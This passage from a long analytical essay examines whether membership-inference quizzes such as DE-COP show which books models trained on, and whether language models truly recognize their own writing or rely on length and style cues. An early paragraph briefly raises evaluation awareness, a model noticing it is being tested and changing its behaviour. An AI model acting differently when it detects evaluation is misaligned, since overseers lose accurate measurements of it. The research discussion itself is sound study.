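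3. **Does self-preference depend on self-recognition?** A judge could favour its own answers because it recognizes them, or because it likes the kind of answer it writes. Either would distort a ranking, but only a judge with the general taste would favour a stranger's answer in the same style. Barkhordar and Thapa look for what is left after subtracting taste by giving the same pairs to other judges, so here two leading proponents of the shortcut view rely on a baseline.

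4. **Does evaluation awareness survive a change of format?** The change can go in two directions. If a model misses a test once it is worded like a casual chat, the inclusive view can say that the model lost its evidence. If it takes a real request for a test because the request is laid out like an exam, it is simply wrong, and that is much harder for the inclusive view to absorb. The answer may also depend on what researchers measure. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, distinguish a change in a model's behaviour, a difference in its internal activations, and evidence that the activations cause the behaviour. A model can show one of these without the others.

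## Memorization: can a quiz with paraphrased options show what a model was trained on?

The Harry Potter question comes from BookTection, a collection of quiz items that Duarte and colleagues built from 165 books to test their method, DE-COP. Whether a baseline can cancel the surface cue in such a quiz depends on the books it comes from. BookTection's suspect books came out in 2021 or earlier, and most are classics or bestsellers. Its new books came out in 2023 or later, after the tested models' training data ended. Duarte and colleagues left out books from 2022 because some models' training data ends partway through that year.

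DE-COP has five steps.

1. The researchers draw an average of 34 passages at random from each book. In the main experiments, a passage is about 128 tokens long.
2. Claude 2.0 writes three paraphrases of each passage.
3. The model being tested answers the question in all 24 orders of the four options, so 30 passages produce 720 answers. The share of correct answers is the book's guess rate.
4. If outsiders can see the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, the researchers correct them for favourite letters. They use 30 further new books, on which each letter should average 25%, and adjust each letter by the amount it departs from that.
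5. The researchers compare the guess rates of the suspect books with those of the new books.

### The first results

On five models that reveal token probabilities, DE-COP separated the two groups of books with an average AUROC of 0.921. Min-K%-Prob, the earlier method that Duarte and colleagues treat as the main rival, averaged 0.840. It uses only the least probable tokens in a passage, on the theory that text from the training data contains fewer tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. A cruder method averaged 0.900. It compares how well the model predicts a passage with how well it predicts the same passage in lower case. On GPT-3 this method scored 0.957 and DE-COP 0.863, although cost had limited DE-COP to 70 books there.

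Duarte and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 had average guess rates of 72% and 73% on suspect books. When they instead gave these models the first 32 tokens of a passage and asked for the rest, about 5% of attempts succeeded. The difference is less striking than it looks, because random guessing would score 25% on the quiz and almost nothing on the completion task, and AI-text detection can help only with the quiz.

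Nobody outside the companies knows which books the models trained on, so Duarte and colleagues also built arXivTection, a set of 50 research papers from the preprint server arXiv. Developers commonly train on arXiv papers. Half of the set dates from before 2022 and half from 2023. The AUROC was 0.908 for Claude 2.1, 0.726 for LLaMA-2 70B and 0.736 for Mixtral 8x7B.

All these AUROCs run somewhat high because of how Duarte and colleagues calculate them. According to Rosenblat and colleagues, the procedure finds the cut-off that best separates the two groups, labels each book by that cut-off, and then computes the AUROC from the labels. Even random scores come out above 0.5 this way, because some cut-off always separates the groups slightly by chance. When Rosenblat and colleagues tried both calculations on their own data, this one raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini, but only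 from 0.82 to 0.84 for GPT-4o. The inflation therefore matters little for a score like 0.97 and more for one like 0.73.

### People and other paraphrasers as controls

Duarte and colleagues ran two checks that bear on whether surface cues could explain the results. In the first, ten people took the quiz on passages from 25 books in each group. They averaged 34%, which by the formula given earlier means they spotted the human-written option about 12% of the time and otherwise guessed. People are a poor control because models may use cues that people miss.

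The human check was meant to establish that the paraphrases were equally good in both groups, so that the quiz was equally hard for old and new books. But people did better on the new books. Duarte and colleagues find this reassuring, since the models did better on the old ones. They also mention that some raters were not native speakers and may have struggled with the more formal English of older books. Whatever the reason, the two halves of the quiz were not equally hard for these readers, and the baseline argument works only if they are equally hard for a model that has memorized none of the books.

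In the second check, ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude 2.0, and Claude 2.1's AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.884. Duarte and colleagues suggest that a model may be slightly better at spotting text it generated itself, which may be true but doesn't quite explain the fall. If Claude 2.1 spots Claude 2.0's paraphrases more easily, its guess rate should rise on old and new books alike, and the gap between them should shrink. For Claude 2.0's paraphrases to give the higher AUROC, the extra detection would have to help more with the old books, or the two sets of paraphrases would have to differ in some other way. The check shows that the score depends on which model writes the wrong options, but it doesn't explain the difference.

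### Changing single words

One way to weaken the cue is to alter the text less. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) looks for contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into a model's training data. GPT-4 makes altered copies of a benchmark item by replacing words with synonyms, and it must leave the sentence structure and every symbol unchanged. The tested model sees three altered copies, the original and a fifth option, "none of these".

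Golchin and Surdeanu first give the model a quiz containing only altered copies, to find which letters it avoids. They then put the original under those letters. On 100 items from the AG News dataset, GPT-4 never chose B when all the options were altered, and still never chose it when B held a new altered copy. When B held the original, GPT-4 chose it 88 times.

This rules out a preference for the letter B, but GPT-4 might still have picked the originals because they read more naturally than versions with synonyms swapped in. Ruling that out requires originals the model has never seen. Golchin and Surdeanu ran such a test with other models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They trained each on 1,000 items from datasets newer than the model, then gave it 100-item quizzes. The models picked between 70 and 87 originals when all 100 items came from the 1,000 they were trained on, and between 2 and 5 when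 none did.

The low false-alarm rate is good evidence that those two models weren't just spotting the unaltered text. The rate was higher in quizzes that mixed 50 trained items with 50 others. The models picked 47 to 49 originals, close to the correct total of 50, but the precision and recall that Golchin and Surdeanu report imply that false alarms offset misses. In the worst case, GPT-3.5 picked 35 of the trained items and 13 of the untrained ones, a false-alarm rate of 26%.

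The study had no such control for GPT-4, which produced its highest estimates, including 95% for the test items of the summarization dataset XSum. GPT-4 had also written the altered copies itself. Golchin and Surdeanu report a lower bound, $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of originals that the model picks. This has the same form as the earlier formula for the share of passages remembered, but here $p_e$ is how often the model picks the original's position when an altered copy is put there instead. The formula corrects for the model's preference for certain positions, but not for any ability to detect machine-written text.

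### Books behind a paywall

Bestsellers raise a further problem for DE-COP, as Duarte and colleagues acknowledge. People quote them widely online, so a model can know many of their sentences without having trained on the books. Technical manuals have fewer fans to quote them. Rosenblat and colleagues gave models the quiz on almost 14,000 paragraphs from 34 O'Reilly Media books. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs the company. Readers without a subscription can see two full chapters of each book and roughly the first 1,500 characters of each other chapter. The rest is behind a paywall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases and was told to keep them similar in length to the original.

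| Model | End of training data | Guess rate on new books | AUROC on paywalled text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 31% | 0.54 | 0.28–0.77 |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.28–0.83 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 78% | 0.82 | 0.60–0.96 |

Rosenblat and colleagues read the last row as a sign that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on paywalled books. They call the finding preliminary and mention more innocent ways the text could have reached the training data, such as quotations on the web or excerpts that users pasted into their questions. The interval is wide because there are few books. The comparison for GPT-4o uses 19 older books and five newer ones, which makes 95 possible pairs. An AUROC of 0.82 means that the older book had the higher guess rate in about 78 of them.

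The result doesn't depend on a single book or on Claude's style. When Rosenblat and colleagues left out each book in turn, GPT-4o's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.87. When they shuffled the labels "old" and "new" at random, only 1.4% of the shuffles did as well as the real labels. On a subsample of 1,280 paragraphs, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.74 with paraphrases by Claude, 0.85 with those by Google's Gemma 4 and 0.81 with those by Qwen 3.5.

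More surprisingly, GPT-4o seemed at first to recognize paywalled text better than the free text of the same books, for which its AUROC was 0.64. In a November 2026 revision, Rosenblat and colleagues compared the last free passage of each chapter with the first paywalled one, and the free passages scored slightly higher, at 0.80 against 0.74. The free text consists largely of chapter openings, which have their own stock phrases. Rosenblat and colleagues now treat this comparison as secondary.

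### Detection in a one-letter quiz

GPT-4o found the original in 78% of cases in books that came out after its training data ended, even though it had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. This shows that it uses something like AI-text detection in a quiz about a book.

Some of GPT-4o's 78% score on the five new books may come from memory. Rosenblat and colleagues later discovered that O'Reilly had released draft chapters of two of them before GPT-4o's training cutoff. Those two books supply about 45% of the paragraphs. But even if GPT-4o answered every question from them correctly, it must have scored about 60% on the other three books to reach 78% overall, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

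GPT-4o was close to useless as a detector on single documents, where Desai and colleagues measured its accuracy on prose at 55%. If its mistakes there consisted mostly of calling machine prose human, the earlier formula for a model that labels each option separately would predict a guess rate of about 28%, which is 50 points too low. The quiz is a different task. The model only has to notice which of four versions of a paragraph differs from the rest, and it can do that without knowing what machine-written text looks like in general. Forced synonyms are hard to miss when the versions appear side by side. In one of Rosenblat and colleagues' examples, the author recommends "local and online user groups", which one paraphrase turns into "regional and virtual meetups" and another into "area-based and internet-hosted gatherings".

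Tests on single documents can therefore badly understate how well a model will do on a quiz. The earlier estimates of 75% to 86% for the guess rates of Claude Fable 5.2, a far better detector than GPT-4o, are probably also too low.

### How a high baseline hides memory

Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of detection in principle, but the better the detection, the smaller the gap that is left. The formula for the share of passages remembered, *r*, can be rearranged as

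$$G_{\text{suspect}} = r + (1-r)\,G_{\text{new}}$$

A model answers correctly on the passages it remembers, and on the rest it does as well as it would on a new book. If it remembers a share $r$ of the suspect passages, the gap between the two guess rates is $r(1-G_{\text{new}})$. The table shows how this gap shrinks as the baseline $G_{\text{new}}$ rises for a model that remembers 30% of the suspect passages. The 30% is an invented figure for illustration, since nobody knows the true share for any of these models. The first three baselines are those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. At the fourth, Rosenblat and colleagues expect that single paragraphs could no longer reveal any difference.

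| Guess rate on new books | Guess rate on suspect books | Gap | Share of memory that a false gap of 4 points would imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 51.7% | 20.7 points | 6% |
| 57% | 69.9% | 12.9 points | 9% |
| 78% | 84.6% | 6.6 points | 18% |
| 96% | 97.2% | 1.2 points | 100% |

A gap of 6.6 points is still visible, because Rosenblat and colleagues have about 450 paragraphs per book for GPT-4o, so chance alone should move a book's guess rate by only about two points. A gap of 1.2 points would be too small to distinguish from chance for any single book. The formula also assumes that memory and detection are independent. If the passages a model remembers tend to be the distinctive ones it would have spotted anyway, the gap is smaller still.

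More passages would reduce the noise but wouldn't fix the problem in the last column. Suppose a model remembers nothing but scores 4 points higher on old books than on new ones because the human passages in the old books are easier to spot. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's baseline, a researcher who trusts the subtraction would conclude that the model remembers 6% of the old passages. With GPT-4o's baseline, the same 4 points would look like 18%, and with a baseline of 96% they would look like perfect recall. As models get better at detection, real memory raises their scores by less, and a small difference in difficulty between the old and new books looks like more memory.

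This counts in favour of DE-COP's earliest results. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 31% on new O'Reilly books, barely above chance. If ChatGPT's baseline on new novels was similarly low, most of its 72% on famous books must have come from familiarity with their text. With current models, the baseline on the same quiz would be so high that familiarity could raise the score very little.

### Old books against new ones

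Comparing books by publication date is the weakest part of the design. Old and new books differ in vocabulary, subject and style, and any of these differences might make the human passage easier or harder to pick out.

Rosenblat and colleagues use a smaller model, GPT-4o Mini, as a control for such shifts. Its near-chance AUROC rules out only a shift in cues that GPT-4o Mini can use. After a correction for guessing, its 57% on new books means it spotted the original 43% of the time, against 71% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o evidently uses cues that the smaller model misses, and if those cues have changed over the years, the smaller model's score won't show it. A fair control would be a model that wasn't trained on either group of books but detects paraphrases as well as GPT-4o does.

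GPT-4o Mini's near-chance score also depends on the paraphraser. On the subsample, its AUROC was 0.51 with Claude's paraphrases, 0.61 with Gemma's and 0.68 with Qwen's. With so few books, the rise could be chance. If it isn't, either GPT-4o Mini has memorized some of the books or dates do have an effect, and either way the model isn't the clean comparison that the argument depends on.

The November revision adds a more direct test. Rosenblat and colleagues recomputed the AUROC for single paragraphs as if the training data had ended at other dates. If style drifted steadily, a false cutoff in 2021 or 2022 should separate the books about as well as the true one. False cutoffs before October 2023 gave 0.53 to 0.58, and the true one gave 0.635. We would expect this pattern if the model remembered the books, but the interval around 0.635 runs from 0.504 to 0.750, which includes all the results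 from those false cutoffs.

Some false cutoffs after October 2023 did better than the true one, which led Rosenblat and colleagues to check the new books and find the two with early drafts online. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the study wrongly counted both books as unfamiliar, and its estimate is too low. Without *Building Green Software*, the AUROC for free and paywalled text together rises from 0.79 to 0.86. This explanation is plausible, but the two books are also the earliest of the five new ones, from February and March 2024, while the other three date from June and July. A gradual change in how easy the originals are to spot would produce the same pattern.

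There is reason to expect drift around these years because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and some writers may have used it or a rival to draft or polish books published in 2024. Their paragraphs would then look less human beside the paraphrases, and the guess rate on new books would fall for reasons unrelated to memory. The false cutoffs before October 2023 can't rule this out, because each one counts some books from before ChatGPT as new along with those from 2024. That would dilute the effect, so the true cutoff would tend to separate the books better even if GPT-4o remembered nothing. The problem will grow because an audit of a future model will need still newer books for its baseline.

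### The wider case against splitting by date

Membership inference in general has the same weakness. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate supposed training texts from supposed new ones by looking only at the texts. On common test collections, they did better than published methods that consult the language model. A method's high AUROC on such a collection may therefore reflect the age of the texts. DE-COP is less exposed to this problem than most methods because it compares each passage with its own paraphrases, not with passages of another date. But if simple classifiers can tell old texts from new ones that easily, researchers can't assume that old and new texts are equally easy to distinguish from their paraphrases.

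*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that suggests how large the effect of dates can be. Its method uses no machine-written options. It gives a model the first half of a text, samples many continuations, and measures how much of the real second half appears in them. On Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024, the method reached an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder set from old and new versions of the *same* articles, with similar lengths, so that the two groups no longer differed in topic. The AUROC fell to 0.55, which removed most of the apparent success. Some of the fall is expected, because a model that memorized the old version of an article will also reproduce parts of the new one.

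*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) makes the objection in its most general form. A score can count as proof only if we know how often a model that had not trained on the text would score as high. No such model exists, and testing the original model on later texts is only a substitute. The same argument applies to DE-COP, unless someone decided at random, before training, which of several versions of a text to release.

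### Re-tests on other texts

Hallinan and colleagues also ran DE-COP itself on several collections. On BookMIA, a set of books split by date that supplied most of BookTection's titles, it separated older books from newer ones with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 for three versions of GPT-3.5. On Wikipedia articles, it scored close to chance for GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.50 on the easier set and 0.51 on the harder one.

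They then turned to Tülu, a family of open models whose developers published the data used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This meant they did not have to infer membership from dates. The non-members came from datasets that the developers considered but left out. DE-COP scored between 0.43 and 0.52, while the method based on continuations scored between 0.70 and 0.86. The higher scores may be partly due to differences between the chosen and rejected datasets, but the same differences did not help DE-COP detect membership.

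Hallinan and colleagues suspect that weaker models can't handle the multiple-choice format. That is plausible for the Tülu models, the smallest of which has 7 billion parameters, but not for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may spot paraphrases of Wikipedia so reliably that no gap remains, but Hallinan and colleagues don't report the guess rates needed to check this. Alternatively, a model may need to train on many copies of a text to develop a preference that the quiz can detect. Famous novels are copied that often, but the average encyclopedia entry may not be. If either explanation is right, a score near chance is poor evidence that a company left a text out of its training data.

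Part of the trouble is that these collections test short texts one at a time. Duarte and colleagues designed DE-COP for whole books, where it can average hundreds of answers. In the O'Reilly study, GPT-4o's AUROC on paywalled text drops from 0.82 for books to 0.64 for single paragraphs. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) tried the quiz with GPT-3.5 on 600 single passages from BookMIA. Of the passages the quiz marked as memorized, 58% came from the older books, compared with 51.5% if it had marked every passage. The paper's version of the question was also harder than the original, since it left out the title and author and asked only which passage was verbatim from the training data.

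When their own method marked one of the same passages as memorized, it was right 85% of the time, though it found fewer than half of the older passages. It hides a surprising word, such as a character's name, and asks the model to fill it in. The question contains no machine paraphrase, so detecting AI text can't help the model, but other shortcuts can. In one of their examples, from *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Mr. Jaggers tells Pip that his name often appears in somebody's cash-book, and GPT-3.5 correctly supplies Wemmick. A model could know from summaries and study guides that Wemmick is Jaggers's clerk, without having seen the page.

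All of these methods assume that the model trained on the author's own words. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) tests them without that assumption, by fine-tuning a small Llama model on paraphrased versions of its training texts and then applying membership inference to the originals. The methods pick up a signal when the model trained on the unmodified text, but they become much less accurate when it trained on paraphrases. In a quiz like DE-COP, training on paraphrases could also lead a model to choose wrong answers from memory. If a company had a language model reword a novel before training on it, one of the machine-written options might be closer to what the trained model learned than the author's own sentence.

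## Self-recognition: do models know their own text, or pick the longer and better one?

A test of self-recognition needs to compare the model's own text with other texts that are as long and as good. Otherwise, the model can score well by picking whichever text is longer or better. Few of the early tests matched texts in this way, and researchers still disagree about how much self-recognition remains after controlling for length and quality.

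### Two ways to ask

In the pair format, a model receives two answers to the same request and must choose which one it wrote. In the single format, it receives one answer and must answer yes or no to whether it wrote it.

Suppose a model cannot recognize its own writing and always claims the better answer of a pair. Its accuracy is then the share of pairs in which its own answer is better. If model A's answers beat model B's in 80% of pairs, and both models judge quality the same way, A scores 80% and B scores 20%. A appears to recognize its own answers and B appears to mistake A's for its own, but the two scores average 50%, whatever the gap in quality. Real recognition would raise both scores, so averaging them is a useful check. The check is rough, because the average also rises if each model rates its own kind of answer as better, and it can rise or fall if quality affects one model's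 choices more than the other's.

In the single format, the model sees one text at a time, and the main danger is that models differ in how readily they claim authorship. If a model wrote a third of the texts, it can score 67% by always answering "no". Balanced accuracy corrects for this but not for text quality, because a model could answer "yes" to good texts and "no" to bad ones.

Both formats have a further problem when the other text is human-written. The model can then identify its own text just by telling machine-written text from human-written text.

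### Early successes and the "best answer"

Early results suggested that some models could recognize their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without training for the task. Several models in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, also beat chance at telling their own text from a person's. The single format was harder. According to Barkhordar and Thapa's account of the results on summaries, every untrained model except GPT-4 scored near chance on it.

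In the same year, Davidson and colleagues tested ten models with a method based on security questions, such as "What was the name of your kindergarten teacher?" Each model wrote 500 questions whose answers were supposed to help it tell itself from other models. All ten models answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers discarded answers that named a model or company. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five, and made more than 45,000 such choices.

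To compare tests with different numbers of options, the researchers assumed that a model gives each answer a score drawn from a normal distribution, with its own answer's score shifted up by an amount *X*, and picks the highest. With two options, this gives an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with *X* = 1 would be right on 76% of pairs but only about 49% of five-way choices, so 49% out of five is as good a result as 76% out of two. For many of the models, the converted scores agreed closely.

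Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's in 88% of comparisons, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's in only 30%. The two rates average 59%, which is consistent with some self-recognition, but much less than the 88% suggests. The order of preference across models resembled public benchmark rankings, with the clear exception of GPT-4. Limiting answers to 100 or 250 words didn't change the overall pattern.

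On a few questions, models picked out their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because the answer had a preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting. But they did no better on questions they had written themselves than on questions by others, so there was no sign that they could predict which questions would make their answers recognisable. They also had strong position biases. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first, and longer answers made such biases stronger.

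*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) examined one small model in more depth. In paired comparisons, the model could tell its own text from that of comparable models. But Barkhordar and Thapa report that most of this ability disappeared when the texts were the same length.

### Ten models guess who wrote what

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested self-recognition without pairing texts. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500. The prompts asked for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then classified every text twice, once as its own or not, and once by choosing the author from a list of all ten.

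When the models had to pick a text's author from the list, they were right 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named OpenAI or Anthropic models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a longer text.

The yes-or-no results are harder to interpret. Average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, which Bai and colleagues count as failure because always answering "no" would score 90%. But a model that answered "yes" to 80% of its own texts and 30% of the others would have an accuracy of only 71%, despite a balanced accuracy of 75%. Stronger evidence of failure is that no model reached 30% on F1, which penalizes both misses and false claims. Always answering "yes" would score 18% on F1, and the hypothetical model above would score 36%. A model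 with a balanced accuracy above 60% could still score below 30%, however, so these results rule out good self-recognition but not weak self-recognition.

The models did know roughly who they were. Nine of them named the right model family all ten times they were asked "Who are you?" The exception, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, called itself Claude in half of its answers. The written reasoning of four models suggests that they treated GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top tier and credited good writing to them. GPT-5 dismissed its own name on the list as fake, saying that OpenAI hadn't released such a model yet. It also took the phrase "not merely X but Y" as a mark of Claude in a text that Gemini had written. A count showed that Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model.

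### Who claims the longer program

The cues are easier to measure in computer code. Barkhordar and Thapa had five models released in 2025 solve short Python problems from three benchmarks, then tested the models in both formats.

In the single format, balanced accuracy ran from 49% to 58% across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Only two results, both from Grok 4 Fast, were still significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests. In the better of the two, Grok labelled 89% of its own solutions as its own, but also 72% of the solutions from other sources.

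The models differed far more in how often they claimed to have written a solution. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 tries, and sometimes replied that it couldn't know. Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes to at most 6% of solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to between 58% and 88%. On one benchmark, Haiku and Gemini both had a balanced accuracy of 51%, but Haiku's raw accuracy was 67% and Gemini's was 38% because Gemini said yes much more often.

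The pair format produced much more extreme scores. The table lists all 14 pairings, sorted by how often the model's own program was longer.

| Model tested | Rival | Own program longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% |
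| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 45.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 2% | 41.1% |

The two columns of percentages correlate at 0.93. Claude Haiku seems to recognize its own code when the rival is DeepSeek but to reject it when the rival is GPT-5. The 14 accuracies, which cover both directions of seven pairs of models, average 52.6%. If the models recognized their own code to any great extent, this average should be much higher.

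DeepSeek's row is the most useful for deciding between the shortcut view and the inclusive view. Its programs are nearly always the shorter ones, yet it picked the longer program as its own about two-thirds of the time or more. If it had correctly used length as a clue to its own habits, it would usually have picked the shorter program.

GPT-5 relied on a slightly different cue, the docstring, which is a written description of what the code does, placed at the top. All of GPT-5's programs have one, while Grok's usually don't. When exactly one program in a GPT-5 and Grok pair had a docstring, GPT-5 claimed that program 85% of the time. Against Haiku and Gemini, which also document their code, it scored no better than chance. The comparison with Haiku and Gemini is close to what a fair test needs, and it isn't impossibly hard, since a simple classifier trained on character patterns separated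 GPT-5's programs from theirs at least 99% of the time.

### Removing the cues

Barkhordar and Thapa next rewrote every program using fixed rules. They deleted docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes), renamed local variables to v0, v1 and so on, and standardized the layout. The programs passed the same tests as before. The researchers left out the pairs that became identical.

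After the rewriting, GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, while DeepSeek's accuracy against GPT-5, which had been far below chance, rose to 56.5%. Across all the repeated tests, including some in which a model judged the work of others, ten of twelve results were between 44% and 58%, and none of the ten differed significantly from chance. The two exceptions followed differences in length that remained after the rewriting. In one, Claude Haiku still chose GPT-5's longer programs as its own and scored 35.3%.

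These results don't rule out some recognition, since the intervals for the ten extend up to 14 points from chance. Most of the repeats also took place six months after the originals, and the companies may have updated the models in between.

The trained classifier still picked out GPT-5's rewritten programs 93–96% of the time, depending on the rival, so GPT-5 failed even though the code contained enough evidence to tell its programs from the rival's.

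### Holding quality equal

St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well models would recognize their own text against that of rivals of equal quality, instead of removing cues. They tested 21 models on summaries, general conversation, safety questions and code. They measured quality by Elo scores from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers.

In the ordinary pair format, a 100-point Elo lead over the rival raised a model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The researchers also used almost the same prompt to ask models which answer was better. Across models, how often they preferred their own answers explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they claimed to have written them, depending on the kind of text.

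At equal Elo scores, the estimated accuracy averaged 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts. On pairs, Qwen 3.0 80B reached 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. On single texts, Opus 4.1 was the best at 62%, while Qwen and Gemini both dropped to 51%. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. It raised Kimi-K2's estimated accuracy on pairs from 56% to 65%, but lowered Qwen's and Opus 4.1's.

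These are the best results in favour of self-recognition between models, but equal Elo scores are a loose control, because two models with the same overall rating can differ considerably on one kind of task. The study also didn't control for length. Qwen was most accurate on summaries, at about 95%, where the instructions asked for a "very long and detailed" summary. If Qwen responded with longer summaries than its rivals did, it could have reached that accuracy by picking the longer text as its own. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when it saw one text at a time, which fits this explanation, though a comparison also gives a model more information.

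The researchers also placed the texts in the conversation as the model's own earlier replies. At equal Elo scores, estimated accuracy on pairs rose to 79% for Opus 4.1 and from 54% to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a single reply, every model stayed within five points of chance.

Training helps models recognize their own text, though unevenly. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on about 100 examples per kind of text, then tested each on formats and kinds of text it hadn't trained on. Most scores rose. After training in one format, Qwen 3.0 30B gained 50 points or more on pairs in other formats, while GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed. After training on pairs from one kind of text, Llama 3.1 8B gained 54 points on safety questions, while Qwen lost 28.

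The researchers also trained two of the models to claim a different model's writing, and this worked too. After training on general conversation to claim the output of GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen improved at doing so by 75 points on summaries and 95 on safety questions, but did not improve on code. The safety questions were an easy case, because GPT-OSS 120B refuses to answer most of them. Still, if a model can learn to claim another model's style, success after training shows that it has linked the word "mine" to a style, not that it has any special access to its own past.

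### Signs of authorship inside the model

A model might contain information about who wrote a text without using it to answer. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in three open models with about 8 billion parameters each. When shown one text at a time and asked directly whether they had written it, the models averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy. Yet their final-layer activations for their own texts were visibly different from those for texts by other authors.

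To use this difference, Zhou and colleagues found the 64 directions that best describe the activations for a model's own texts, and another 64 for a rival model's texts. They assigned each new text to whichever set captured more of its activation, then pushed the activation towards the word for the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for a DeepSeek model.

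The higher scores measure the classifier's accuracy, however, because the push made each model repeat the classifier's verdict. They show that the activations carry the information. The researchers attribute the poor direct answers to information lost when a model turns its activations into words, but that can't be the whole explanation. The choice between "yes" and "no" depends on a weighted sum of those same activations, much like a linear probe. The information was available at that point, but the weights for "yes" and "no" weren't suited to extracting it.

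The results also depend on whose text the model's own is compared with. Qwen's texts could be told apart from human ones 99.5% of the time, and the DeepSeek model's 98% of the time. Both figures fell to between 66% and 86% when the comparison was with text from the other open models. Much of the apparent self-recognition is therefore detection of AI-written text.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, report even better results, but the same problem applies more strongly. They trained a linear probe on the activations of four small models to separate each model's one- or two-sentence news summaries from summaries by BBC journalists. Without the article or the prompt, the AUROC was still between 0.986 and 1.0. When they removed capital letters and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

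They call this self-recognition, but all the alternative summaries were written by humans. One of their linear probes, trained to separate Llama 3.1 8B's summaries from human ones, was right 98.0% of the time on Llama's text. In a follow-up, they replaced Llama's summaries with those of Ministral 3 8B, a model from another company, and the same probe was right 98.7% of the time, so it had evidently learned to detect machine writing in general.

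A linear probe trained on Ministral's summaries was more selective: its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's text to about 80% on the Llama models' text. But Ministral's summaries were also much longer, averaging 44 tokens, compared with 27 to 31 for the Llama models and 26 for the journalists. The probe may have classified Llama summaries as human partly because they were short.

A model's claim to have written a text also seems to have its own representation, separate from any information about who wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct that controls this claim. According to Zhou and colleagues, steering the model one way or the other along this direction makes it claim or deny having written a text, regardless of who wrote it.

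One experiment points to a kind of self-recognition that doesn't depend on style. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in their reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. He repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern for another random word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the reply.

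So Opus 4.1 was checking the word against its own earlier activations, which no outside reader could do from the text. This comes much closer to the privileged access that Song and colleagues require. But this check works only within one conversation, and only an odd word stands out so clearly. A similar check was possible in principle when St. Amand and colleagues asked models whether a single earlier reply was their own or another model's sensible answer to the same question. At equal Elo scores, the estimated accuracy was close to chance, although Opus 4.1 did far better when it had two replies to compare.

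### Naming the lab without claiming the text

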